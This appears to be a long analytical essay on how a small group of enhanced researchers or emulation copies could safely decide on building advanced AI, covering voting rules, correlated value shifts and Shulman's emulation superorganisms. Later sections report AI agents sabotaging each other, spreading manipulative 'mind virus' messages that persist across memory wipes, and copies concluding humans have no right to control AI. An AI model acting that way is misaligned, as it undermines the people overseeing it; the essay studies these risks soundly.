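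They reply that successful rebels may simply be more memorable than failed ones. The result of the vote also depends on who votes, since the public might have supported the leak. And even if unilateral action has done more good than harm so far, this may be because obedience to authority was suppressing too much of it, in which case the curse would have brought people closer to the right amount.

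*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, argues that this gives dissidents too little credit. It adds Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis to the list of beneficial dissidents, and argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, from lost funding to imprisonment. Where special caution is needed, as with weapons technology, it recommends arguing about the specific harm instead of appealing to a general rule. One commenter replied that such cases are weak evidence about the model, because Ellsberg and the colleagues who kept quiet may not have been pursuing the same good. Another suggested that people should think unilaterally but act multilaterally.

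In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but thinks existing institutions usually handle the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing are meant to catch them. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where such protection is missing: for rare disasters, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies. Future AI falls into all three groups.

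This seems the right way to divide the cases. The researchers' decision to build a powerful AI may be irreversible, and no later stage would catch their mistake. Examples of dissidents whose failures would have been survivable are therefore weak evidence for letting one researcher make that decision alone. They are better evidence for letting any member publish a warning, as long as the warning doesn't reveal how to build something dangerous.

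### The cost of a veto

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the model works the same way with the signs reversed. If an action's true value is +1 and all twenty people must agree to it, there is a 97% chance that at least one will wrongly block it. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution alone. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may reflect an honest view that the resolution would do harm.

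A veto also lets a divergent member stop a needed step. If a step needs k votes out of twenty, 21 − k members can block it. The table uses the same independent 5% risk as before.

| Votes needed to act | Divergent members can force a step | Divergent members can block a step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | practically never |
| 3 | 7.5% | practically never |
| 11 | 5 in 10 billion | 1 in 90 million |
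| 16 | practically never | 0.3% |
| 18 | practically never | 7.5% |
| 20 | practically never | 64% |

Any rule between eleven and sixteen votes keeps both risks low. With the common cause, however, neither risk falls below 2% under any rule.

Honest mistakes further narrow the choice of how many people must agree. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analysed the trade-off between accepting bad projects and rejecting good ones. Requiring more votes in a committee of fixed size makes the first error rarer but the second more common. Suppose that each of the twenty researchers recognises a safe design 80% of the time, wrongly approves an unsafe one 20% of the time, and errs independently. If eleven votes are enough, the group approves about 1 in 1,800 unsafe designs and rejects fewer than 1 in 300 safe ones. If it needs sixteen, it approves about 1 in 70 million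 unsafe designs but rejects 37% of safe ones. If it needs all twenty, it rejects 99% of safe designs.

Members may also vote more cautiously in a large group. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* explains that each vote has less influence on the result as a committee grows, which can magnify personal biases. For example, a member who fears blame for approving a disaster may vote no, since their vote alone probably won't prevent a good decision.

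How cautious the voting rule should be depends on what happens if the group does nothing. While AI development is halted, rejecting a safe design loses time, whereas approving an unsafe one could kill everyone, so it makes sense to require many votes for approval. The same requirement would be dangerous if the researchers had to vote on shutting down a system already out of control. The authority could require sixteen votes to start a system and only a few to stop it.

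### Weakest links and best shots

The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew a more general distinction between tasks in which the result depends on the lowest contribution and tasks in which it depends on the highest. If each household on an island maintains its own stretch of dike, they face a weakest-link task, because the sea comes in at the weakest stretch. If several laboratories look for a cure and everyone can use the best one found, the search is a best-shot task.

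Avoiding a harm that any member can cause is a weakest-link task, so each extra person raises the chance of failure. Finding the flaw in a dangerous design is a best-shot task. If each of twenty researchers has an independent 10% chance of noticing the flaw, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. The formula is again 1 − (1 − p)^n, but here it gives the group's chance of success. A single researcher three times as likely to notice the flaw would still miss it 70% of the time.

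The benefit depends on whether the person who notices a problem can convince the others, and whether the others have the time and power to stop the step. If one member can take an irreversible step without telling anyone, the other nineteen can't prevent it, however good they are as critics. The authority might therefore let any member delay a step for a fixed period while the others examine the objection. A divergent member could misuse this power, but only to waste time.

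People also put different amounts of effort into the two kinds of task. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected people to rely on others least in weakest-link tasks and most in best-shot tasks, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. In a best-shot task, such as twenty researchers looking for the same flaw, each may assume that somebody else will find it.

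Scott Sagan, a political scientist, raised a similar worry about guards at nuclear plants in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. More guards may make a plant less secure if they share a common failure, leave the work to one another, or make managers overconfident. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of these three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the argument shows only that planners should think carefully about the number of guards, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

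If critics find flaws independently, shirking alone would have to be severe to cancel the advantage of numbers. The group of twenty would do no better than one diligent person only if carelessness cut each member's chance of noticing the flaw from 10% to about 0.5%. Shared failures, like those in Knight and Leveson's missile programs, are a more serious problem.

### The few who want mass harm

The same arithmetic applies if enhancement is open to everybody. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu defend an argument they first made in 2008. It is easier to cause great harm than to do equal good, and scientific progress lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people. In a population as large as the world's, some people will want to do so. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, giving these people better weapons sooner. In this respect it makes the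 world more dangerous until people have an effective moral enhancement, a treatment that strengthens motives such as altruism and a sense of justice.

If one person in a billion wanted mass destruction, a world of eight billion would contain about eight such people, and the chance that it had none would be about 1 in 3,000. A group of twenty people chosen at random would have a 1 in 50 million chance of including one.

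Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, rejects the claim that harming is easier than helping. He cites Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people in 2009 and probably saved everyone on board within moments, and vaccination, which has saved enormous numbers of people from smallpox. Persson and Savulescu answer that Schuringa could save those people only because someone had put them in danger, which is rare, while almost any driver could drive into a crowd on any day. They compare a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards in place to stand and collapses when one is removed. Their argument is stronger, because even if a rescue can be as quick as an attack, as Harris shows, rescuers must stop every sufficiently destructive attack to prevent a catastrophe.

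Harris's objection about coverage is harder to answer. If one malevolent person is enough to cause a catastrophe, moral enhancement would have to reach everybody, and even then it might reduce malevolence without eliminating it. Gyngell and Easteal, in *Cognitive Diversity and Moral Enhancement*, add that no vaccination programme has easily reached everyone. If treatment worked perfectly and reached 99% of people, and the eight dangerous people were as likely to accept it as anyone else, the chance of missing at least one of them would still be 8%. The true figure would be higher, since Persson and Savulescu themselves expected the people who most need the treatment to be the least willing to take it. They concluded that treatment should be compulsory.

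Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, argues that a voluntary programme might be enough. Rudeness spreads through workplaces somewhat like an infection, so if enough people accepted moral enhancement, bad behaviour might stop spreading even among those who refused it. But when one person can act alone, the people who matter most are individuals or small groups set on mass destruction. Gibson concedes that the programme would not directly stop them, and that societies would still need police and counterterrorism.

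Harris also argues that incompetence can cause catastrophes, which moral enhancement would not prevent, and that if cognitive enhancement is delayed, people will die whom faster science could have saved. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu agree about incompetence, and claim only that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, not that it is sufficient. They also say they don't want to delay cognitive enhancement, since it may be needed to find a moral enhancement, and they recommend pursuing both. They don't explain in either reply how moral enhancement would reach everyone.

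Persson and Savulescu are therefore right that a large enhanced population will contain dangerous people, and Harris is right that improving nearly everyone does not remove the danger if one person can cause a catastrophe. Restricting what anyone can do alone would reduce the risk from people whom a moral treatment misses. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu defend an extreme version of this idea, an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents only the morally atrocious ones.

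Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, propose instead that a small group of scientists who work on moral enhancement receive cognitive enhancement first. Once they had developed a safe moral treatment, other people could have cognitive enhancement if they also accepted the moral treatment. To the objection that one of the first researchers might be evil, Gordon and Ragonese answer that a few carefully selected scientists are very unlikely to include someone who wants to destroy humanity, and that psychological profiling would lower the risk further. They admit that the technology might leak to the public, but consider this risk smaller than that of never developing moral enhancement.

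Their answer works for people who were dangerous before the procedure. But for twenty researchers, a 1 in a billion risk that someone was already dangerous is negligible next to a 5% risk that the enhancement itself changes someone's values.

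## What makes enhanced people's values shift together

If each person's values have a given chance of diverging, the result can be one divergent researcher in a typical cohort or a small chance that the whole cohort diverges at once, depending on what the members have in common. They may share an enhancement method, an upbringing or training, and a position of power, and they may spend time together once they start work. Choosing people of varied backgrounds reduces some of these common factors much more than others.

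### The enhancement method

If all twenty researchers take a drug that also makes people reckless, it will affect them wherever they grew up and whatever they studied. Genetic differences may at least make the shift larger in some of them than in others. Gyngell and Easteal note that common genetic differences affect how people break down caffeine and how strongly it acts on them.

An enhancement method can also shift everyone's values together by improving some abilities and neglecting others. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen points out that traits that are hard to measure are also hard to increase, so in practice enhancement is likely to mean higher IQ. People might then become more capable without becoming wiser. He compares them to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. Members of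 a varied cohort would start with different amounts of wisdom, but the gap between ability and wisdom would widen in all of them.

Genetic methods have a further problem because most genetic variants affect several traits. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that identified 579 variants associated with behaviour related to poor self-regulation. Of these, 93% lay in parts of the genome that researchers had already linked to some other characteristic. A clinic that made the same edits for intelligence in every embryo might therefore change every child's temperament in the same direction, even if it recruited from more countries.

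### Whether enhancement narrows differences

Gyngell and Easteal examined whether enhancement would make people's thinking abilities and styles more alike, as might be expected if everyone moved towards the same ideal. Some drugs do narrow differences. Those that mimic the brain chemical dopamine markedly improve working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, in people who have poor working memory, but improve it much less in people who already have good working memory. Caffeine, however, should widen differences in reaction time, because it would speed up some of the fastest people a lot and some of the slowest hardly at all.

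The general condition is easy to write down:

variance after = variance before + variance of the gains + 2 × covariance of starting score and gain

The covariance between starting scores and gains is negative if low scorers tend to gain more. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 15 and gains have a standard deviation of 5. If the gains are unrelated to the starting scores, the standard deviation of the scores rises slightly, to 15.8. It falls only if the correlation between starting score and gain is below about −0.17. So a drug makes people more alike only if low scorers gain sufficiently more from it than high scorers.

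People might also become more alike because they all want the same level of a trait. Most would probably choose faster mental processing, and a moderate level of impulse control may be best for nearly everyone. Other traits involve a trade-off. People who find it hard to ignore irrelevant stimuli tend to do well on tests of creativity, so a drug that improves focus may make its users less creative. If some people enhanced their focus and others their creativity, they would become less alike.

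Gyngell and Easteal think a coercive state programme could reduce variety, and that free choice would plausibly increase it because people would choose different enhancements or none. But they call the overall effect an open question that depends on which enhancements scientists develop. An authority that gives twenty researchers the same treatment is closer to the state programme than to free choice. Gyngell and Easteal warn that a treatment that raises everyone's IQ but makes them approach problems in similar ways could make the group worse at solving problems.

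Diversity can also make a shared shift hard to notice. If a drug made all twenty members of a diverse cohort more reckless, the more cautious members would still argue with the bolder ones, and the selectors might wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

### What identical twins have in common

Genetic methods could also make people alike on purpose, by cloning one person or giving many embryos the same traits. The best available evidence of how similar such people would be comes from identical twins, who are natural clones. Researchers compare them with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the DNA that varies between people, and attribute any extra similarity between identical twins to genes.

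Genes account for about 30–60% of the differences between people in personality, according to Schwaba and colleagues, and growing up in the same home typically accounts for none. This implies that identical twins' personalities correlate at about 0.3 to 0.6. Their political attitudes are at least as similar. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* (Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg, 2015) cites an Australian study in which conservatism correlated at 0.60 between male identical twins and 0.64 between female ones.

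*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites earlier results for two narrower attitudes. The correlation was 0.88 for right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for collective security and established conventions, and 0.66 for social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others. Both figures are corrected for measurement error, which is one reason they are higher than the others.

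The last column of the table treats these correlations as r in the formula for the effective number of independent people.

| Trait | Correlation between identical twins | Twenty clones count as |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 0.3–0.6 | 1.6–3.0 people |
| Conservatism | 0.60–0.64 | 1.5–1.6 people |
| Social dominance orientation | 0.66 | 1.5 people |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | 0.88 | 1.1 people |

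On this measure, twenty clones would give the authority little more protection than one or two people. Exact copies of an emulation would give even less, because they would start with a correlation of 1. However, the twin studies measured how similar people's attitudes are. The authority needs to know how similarly enhancement would change those attitudes, which nobody has measured. Clones would probably react more alike than strangers would, since genes influence how people respond to drugs.

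A clone of a trusted person would also be less reliably trustworthy than the original. Altruism is substantially heritable, according to research cited in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*. Suppose its correlation between identical twins is 0.5 and the original person is two standard deviations more altruistic than average. The clones would then be, on average, only one standard deviation more altruistic than the general population, and if altruism is normally distributed, about one in eight would be less altruistic than the average person.

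Raising the clones in different families would probably not make them much more independent. *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990) reports on more than 100 sets of twins and triplets who were separated in infancy and raised apart. The identical twins were about as similar in personality and social attitudes as identical twins raised together. *Great minds think different* (Anomaly, Gyngell and Savulescu, 2019) suggests a possible reason for this similarity in politics. The genetic influence on political orientation tends to grow after young people leave home, because they can then choose surroundings that suit their predispositions. Clones from twenty different homes might therefore become more alike as adults.

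### How much escapes genetic control

At least with present knowledge, a cohort engineered towards the same traits would vary much more than a group of clones. *What do polygenic scores really predict?* (Lin, 2026) reports that polygenic scores explain at most 18% of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes. According to Schwaba and colleagues, the common genetic variants that researchers measure account for only about 10% of the differences in personality. If a clinic could make those variants identical in every member, the standard deviation of a personality trait would still be 95% of its ordinary value. Even if a clinic could make all the genes behind a 60% heritable trait identical, 63% of the ordinary standard deviation would remain.

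There are several other reasons to expect variety to survive. Even extensive editing might change only a few hundred places in a genome, whereas two people differ at roughly three million. Chance and experience also shape the brain. And if parents make the choices, many will leave their children's personalities alone or want children who resemble themselves.

Anomaly and colleagues are more worried about parents' choices. Extraverts tend to be a little happier and to earn more, so most parents might choose extraversion if they thought only of their own child. Society could then lose many of the introverts who are good at working through problems alone, although no parent intended this. But very different values can undermine trust, so Anomaly and colleagues suggest that there is an optimum range of variety.

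Giving people similar personalities also wouldn't give them the same politics. Psychologists often describe personality by five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* puts the largest correlations between these traits and political attitudes at about 0.2 to 0.3, so one trait explains at most about 9% of the variation in a political attitude. Selecting for altruism might affect politics more, since *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* found that altruism and interpersonal trust share genetic influences with political personality.

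All this is good evidence that enhanced people would not be identical, but it gives little reason to think their values wouldn't shift together. Genetic selection can move a trait's average a long way without much reducing the variation around it.

### Upbringing and training

A shared childhood seems to affect political attitudes more than it affects personality. Schwabe and colleagues cite a combined estimate from several studies that genes account for 40% of the differences in people's political attitudes, the environment that twins share for 18%, and each person's own experiences for 42%. Kandler and colleagues studied 1,440 German families with twins, including the parents and other siblings to separate these influences more finely. They found that parents pass on authoritarianism through the environment they provide as well as through their genes, but that this environment has a negligible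 effect on social dominance orientation.

Selectors can largely avoid this common cause by choosing adults who grew up in different families and societies, but not if they enhance embryos and raise all the children in one programme. Twin studies may also underestimate how strongly such a programme would shape the children, because these studies measure only the effects of differences between existing homes. They miss influences that reach every home equally, such as a national curriculum. Children who all had the same teachers and heard the same account of why they were created might share far more than one would expect from the 18%.

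Adults with different childhoods may still have learned the same professional habits. Choosing people from several disciplines helps. Knight and Leveson found that students at two universities made the same programming mistakes, so choosing people from several institutions may not help. The authority could also undo the benefit of a diverse selection by putting everyone through the same training course after enhancement.

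### A shared position of power

Twenty people who can decide whether AI development resumes will all face similar pressures. Benson-Tilsen thinks the companies and researchers pushing hardest towards powerful AI may deliberately recruit enhanced people, and can offer them money and status. He also suggests that extremely smart people may become overconfident because they are smarter than everyone around them. They might stop taking advice, or trust themselves too much about when it is acceptable to break a rule. People who are persecuted for being enhanced may also become selfish or reckless.

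Selecting people with varied backgrounds doesn't remove these pressures, because the pressures come with the job. A former judge and a former company founder might respond to them differently, which would lower the correlation somewhat. No measurements support these arguments, however. Benson-Tilsen set out to list every plausible way enhancement might increase the danger from AI, and he says he doesn't believe many of them as he presents them, although some give him pause.

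The authority can do more by changing the position itself. For example, it could limit how long each person serves, or bar anyone who designs a system from voting on whether to build it.

### Close contact after enhancement

People who start out very different can still become alike by working together. Benson-Tilsen argues that a large early cohort of enhanced people might form a fairly cohesive community. As their beliefs converged, they would be more likely to make the same mistakes about AI, and a united group might be worse at noticing its members' flaws. Many of them might go into AI research at once instead of spreading across different fields. They might also be unusually good at persuading society to let them build advanced AI when it should refuse.

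He assumes that enhancement is open to everyone. Twenty people with the same employer, building and secrets would probably be even more cohesive.

Close relationships may continue to shape attitudes in adulthood. In the German twin study, Kandler and colleagues estimated the effect of surroundings that twins share with each other but not with their other siblings. For authoritarianism, this effect was unimportant among 15-year-olds but significant among adults in their twenties, which the researchers found counterintuitive. Perhaps adult twins influence each other or keep the same friends. But the study compared different twins at each age, so the result could also reflect differences between generations.

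The effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, selects for like-minded people. Its organisations look for "value-aligned" people to hire and fund. One member, drawing on experience from 2015 to 2020, argued that this preference was making the movement worse at noticing its own mistakes. In surveys between 2014 and 2019, 64–81% of members favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its results, compared with 23% of philosophers. Only 2–4% favoured deontology, which is based on duties and rules, compared with 25% of philosophers.

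According to this critic, the movement's leaders chose people who thought as they did, and staff moved between organisations that gave money and organisations that received it. Members deferred to a few leaders reputed to be very intelligent. Anyone who questioned a basic assumption risked looking as if they hadn't understood it, so people argued freely about details but much less about foundations. Some members privately shared the critic's worries but kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding. This problem could be worse in an enhanced cohort, because its members would have good grounds for thinking themselves cleverer than their critics.

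Other members disputed parts of this account. Several thought the movement was better at correcting itself than the critic allowed, and one thought a young movement needs a lot of agreement to get started. Another could not think of anything they believed just because a prominent member did, though they said prominent members had sometimes persuaded them with arguments. Someone replied that people who hear arguments mainly from one community will still be biased towards its views. Members also pointed out that consequentialism naturally appeals to people who want to do the most good.

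If so, the survey figures may mostly reflect who joins, and be weak evidence of whether members change one another's minds. The critic admitted that there was little data on how similarly the members thought. The case is therefore better evidence that selecting for shared values produces a uniform group than that contact makes values converge.

In one reply, the writer saw the movement as an interest group that speaks up for future generations, for which efficiency matters more than variety, but agreed that a group about to determine humanity's entire future should be far more varied. A cohort of twenty researchers with the decisive say over advanced AI would be much closer to the second kind.

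Varied recruitment lowers the correlation at the start, but contact between members may raise it again over the following years. The authority could slow this by asking members to write down their judgments before discussing them, and by letting some members live and work elsewhere. Keeping them completely apart would go too far, because members who never talk can't correct each other's honest mistakes.

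## Copying one trusted researcher many times

The authority could also fill all twenty places with copies of one trusted researcher's emulation. At first, their agreement would count for no more than one person's opinion. But the authority could examine one mind far more thoroughly than twenty, and could keep returning to the version it had examined.

### Shulman's procedure

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explained how an organisation might do this. A superorganism, in this sense, is a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. The organisation would take these steps:

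1. It chooses a person whose abilities and values suit the work, and who accepts that individual copies will be deleted.
2. It scans the person's brain and runs the emulation.
3. It saves the emulation's state, makes many copies and tests them with psychological examinations, staged situations and direct observation of the software.
4. If the tests show loyalties it can trust, it keeps the saved state as a template.
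5. It makes as many copies of the template as it needs and lets each one work for a short time.
6. It deletes each copy before experience can change its values, and starts a fresh copy in its place.

The procedure would also raise output. The organisation could save the emulation when it was most rested and focused, and use that state for every short task. For longer work, it could have a copy learn the background and then save a new snapshot. It could teach thousands of copies in different ways and build the next template from the best learner. But each new snapshot is a slightly different mind from the one the testers examined, so the organisation would have to keep testing.

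Shulman expects the copies to cooperate without contracts or courts. Emulations who copied themselves freely would soon drive their wages down to the cost of running them, and unlicensed copying would be hard to stop by law. Members of a superorganism would limit their copying voluntarily because they all want the group to prosper.

Most people would object to being deleted, but Shulman argues that some already hold views that would make it acceptable. In one survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone who thinks this way might regard deletion as no worse than waking up with no memory of the previous night. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts death for a cause, knowing that other copies will carry on. However, the survey question was about a person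 who is replaced by a copy, not about a copy that is deleted while other copies continue. A copy facing deletion in ten minutes may also feel differently from the volunteer who agreed to the scan.

### What testers can learn from one mind

Because a fresh copy doesn't remember earlier tests, as a human candidate would, testers can offer copies the same bribe a hundred times, changing one detail each time to see which one matters. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon considered this ability to test and retest somebody from the same starting point one of the main safety advantages of emulation.

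A template that would betray the authority in one out of every 1,000 tempting situations has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests, so a template that passes them all is probably more reliable than that. But a template with a betrayal rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass about three times out of four. If twenty copies of it each worked three sessions a day, and every session held such a temptation, they would betray the authority about twice a year. The tests also provide little evidence about situations the testers did not think of.

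Test findings about one copy apply to all the others, though perhaps to nobody else. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of notes on a world of genetic clones, predicts that each line of clones would learn its own weaknesses very precisely, but that much of this knowledge would be useless to other lines. The authority would likewise have to start testing again if it wanted a second template.

Copies would also know that they might be in a test. In *The Age of Em*, an economist's forecast of a society of emulations ("ems"), Hanson (2016) expects ems to suspect a simulation whenever something unusual happens, and so to be especially loyal then. This would help the authority in a real crisis, because a disloyal copy could not be sure the crisis was real. But a disloyal copy would pass tests for the same reason, which makes them less informative.

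### A flaw in every copy

If the tests miss a flaw, all twenty copies have it. For example, the researcher may trust elegant proofs too readily. Twenty people with different habits would probably include somebody who checked the assumptions, but twenty copies may all accept the same proof. They may also be reluctant to criticise one another. Hanson expects favouritism among copies of one person to be a worse problem than family favouritism is today, and thinks groups of copies will avoid letting their members argue or compete.

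Language models are the closest existing case of copied minds, because companies run many copies of the same trained network. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how similar the choices of AI agents can be. These agents are language models set up to carry out tasks with tools. When 30 agents began building a game together, 18 gave their separate lines of work the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, and many of them tried to get a place by requesting one about 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The strategy might have worked for one agent alone, but it failed because so many used it.

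Copies are also all vulnerable to the same manipulation. Hanson expects emulations to fear "mind theft", in which somebody steals a copy of their mental state. A thief could try one argument after another on the stolen copy, restarting it after each failure. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, 3,000 attempts would give the thief a 95% chance of finding one that worked. The thief could then use it on all twenty researchers. Regularly resetting the researchers would make this easier, because it would return them to the state the thief had practised on.

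Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, did something similar with AI agents. They repeatedly altered messages, tested them on agents and kept those that spread best. Some of these ideas survived memory wipes between conversations because the agents had saved them in files. Susceptibility varied greatly between models, and a brief warning made agents almost immune. Copies would all share this defence, just as they would share a weakness, but someone has to notice the manipulation before warning them.

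### Uniform forces and world government

Shulman also considered how a government could copy a trusted template billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police, replacing each officer with a fresh copy after a short period of work. There might be one officer for every resident. Such a force could stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction and uphold a liberal constitution, but it could equally maintain a permanent totalitarian state.

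A ruler who orders human police to fire on a peaceful crowd can't be sure that enough of them will obey. If the police are all copies of one person, the ruler can test the order on one copy in a simulation and look for another template if it refuses. Once a copy obeys, the whole force probably will too. A template that reliably refuses unlawful orders would protect the public just as completely, so it matters a great deal who chooses the template.

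The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) expects that the most "robot-like" people would be chosen for copying, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. Copying such people would be dangerous in a police force. It would also be a mistake in the authority's own project, because a docile researcher may not warn that the AI design the authority hopes to build is unsafe.

Uniform forces could also make war more likely. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its rival with a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would consider those losses a disaster, but members of a superorganism might accept them because the survivors could soon replace the dead with new copies.

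Shulman concludes that superorganisms would make it easier to form a singleton, a single authority that controls the whole world. This raises the risk that a government with terrible values takes over and can never be removed. But a singleton could also prevent unlimited competition among emulations, in which a lineage that gained a little productivity by risking madness or a change of values could displace all the others, until nothing that humans care about remained. Governments could also use copies from several lineages to police treaties. Shulman advises selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations carefully, so that any later singleton has more humane values.

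Salamon thought emulation would probably improve humanity's chances on balance. If a country were four years ahead of its rivals and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, those emulations would have 4,000 years of thinking time to design safe AI. Salamon also pointed out that a "Big Brother" government could use saved states to keep people's goals from changing, and that moral objections might prevent such a programme.

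### Do shared values make copies cooperate?

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that species and human organisations often achieve strong loyalty in small groups but rarely in large ones, even though large groups have much to gain from it. He takes this as evidence that sharing values is difficult on a large scale. The parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, which can change their values, and finding and correcting those changes may take a lot of resources.

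Hanson also objects that copies with identical values can still coordinate poorly, because each has to know what the others know and expect them to act on it. It also matters what the shared values are, since copies of a selfish researcher would each want scarce resources for themselves. A commenter on the post noted that copies who all put the individual first would not form a superorganism.

Experiments with AI agents support this objection. In Anthropic's report, groups of four copies of one model chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. After discussion, most models' groups chose correctly in only 17–36% of cases, although groups of the strongest model did so in about 85%. In another experiment,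 three copies of one model each received orders to rewrite the same program in a different language. They began sabotaging one another, even though they had been identical until they read their orders. With the strongest model, 98% of these conflicts eventually ended in a truce.

Copies don't always coordinate well, even when their interests are identical. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can signal with a lamp without losing points, but the players have not agreed what the lamp means. The first player can instead give up 5 points to let the partner see the animal.

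A copy that knows its partner is another copy should be able to predict how its partner will interpret the lamp from how it would interpret the lamp itself. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it almost stopped paying to show the animal and switched the lamp on for both animals, so its partner couldn't tell from the lamp which animal it was. Gemini 3 Pro did coordinate with itself because it consistently used the lit lamp to mean a cat. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that using models from the same family improved coordination without communication, although humans did better on one of the tasks. Similarity can therefore help, but only if the copies reason consistently.

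Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could cheaply achieve most of the gains Shulman describes. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect them from copies of other people, so extending those rights to copies of the same person would cost little.

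This is a good answer to Shulman's argument about productivity, but it doesn't help much with the authority's problem. A contract works when a court can punish whoever breaks it, and if a researcher starts a dangerous AI system that escapes control, there may be no court left. Hanson's objection about scale is also weak against a project with twenty copies, since Hanson accepts that workers copied from one trained emulation would find it somewhat easier to share values. The stronger objection here is that resets would throw away what the copies learn.

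Hanson also expects copying to concentrate the workforce in a few lineages. Employers would copy whoever did a job best, and competition would drive out nearly everyone else. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that most emulations would be copies of "a few hundred humans". *The Age of Em* puts the number at about a thousand, in a population of billions or perhaps trillions. With a trillion emulations and a thousand lineages, each original person would have about a billion copies on average. A hidden flaw in one person could then affect a billion workers, even though nobody had planned a uniform workforce.

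### Drift and learning

Copies begin to differ as soon as they have different experiences. One may spend a month with engineers who are eager to build, while another reads accident reports. If their values change like a random walk, the variance of each copy's departure from the template is vT, where T is the time since it started and v is the variance it gains per hour. Suppose the template also has a hidden flaw of size b. The expected squared distance between the average of n copies and the trusted aims is then:

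b² + vT/n

Resets keep T small, and a larger group makes n bigger. Both reduce the effect of drift, but neither reduces b².

How much resets help therefore depends on the decision rule. Suppose that in the earlier example, with a 2% shared risk and a 3% risk for each member, the shared risk is that the template has a serious flaw. If resets cut each copy's own risk of drifting to 0.1% over the whole project, the risk that some copy does harm by acting alone falls from 47% to about 4%. The risk of a divergent majority stays at about 2%, because nearly all of it comes from the template.

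Hanson estimates that using a copy for a short task and then ending it cuts costs by a factor of two or three, because the worker needs no rest or retirement, but what the copy learned is lost. Suppose each new copy needs two hours to read its predecessors' notes. In an eight-hour session, it spends 75% of its time on new work. In a forty-hour session this rises to 95%, but by the end the copy has typically drifted about 2.2 times as far from the template. On a difficult problem the notes keep getting longer. Once they take eight hours to read, a copy with an eight-hour session has no time for new work.

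The authority could then turn an experienced copy into the new template. This saves reading time, but if that copy has drifted, all its successors inherit the change. If the tests miss a slight shift each time the authority changes the template, the shifts can add up. The authority should therefore keep the original template and compare new ones with it. It also can't easily combine what different copies have learned, because, as Hanson points out, there may be no way to merge minds that have adapted to different tasks.

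Hanson expects a mind left running indefinitely to become less flexible with experience and, within a few subjective centuries, unable to compete with younger minds. The authority could let copies run and reset them only when something goes wrong, much as *The Age of Em* expects depressed or lovesick emulations to return to an earlier version of themselves. But it would first have to recognise the problem, and a well-hidden change of aims is harder to recognise than depression.

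There may also be milder remedies. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that language models' departures from a user's instructions levelled off as a conversation went on, and that simple reminders of the goal lowered the level. If people's values behaved in the same way, regular reminders could partly replace resets without erasing anything. But reminders may not help when a person has changed their mind about a goal, because they usually still remember what it was.

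### When the problem itself changes the copies' minds

Resets work best against divergence caused by chance experiences, such as a month spent with overconfident colleagues, and less well when the research itself causes it. Suppose the template would conclude, after fifty hours of thinking about advanced AI, that humans have no right to control it. An eight-hour limit stops any copy from reaching that conclusion alone. But designing safe AI would take far more than eight hours, so each copy has to continue from its predecessors' notes. By the seventh session, the chain of copies may have reached the same conclusion.

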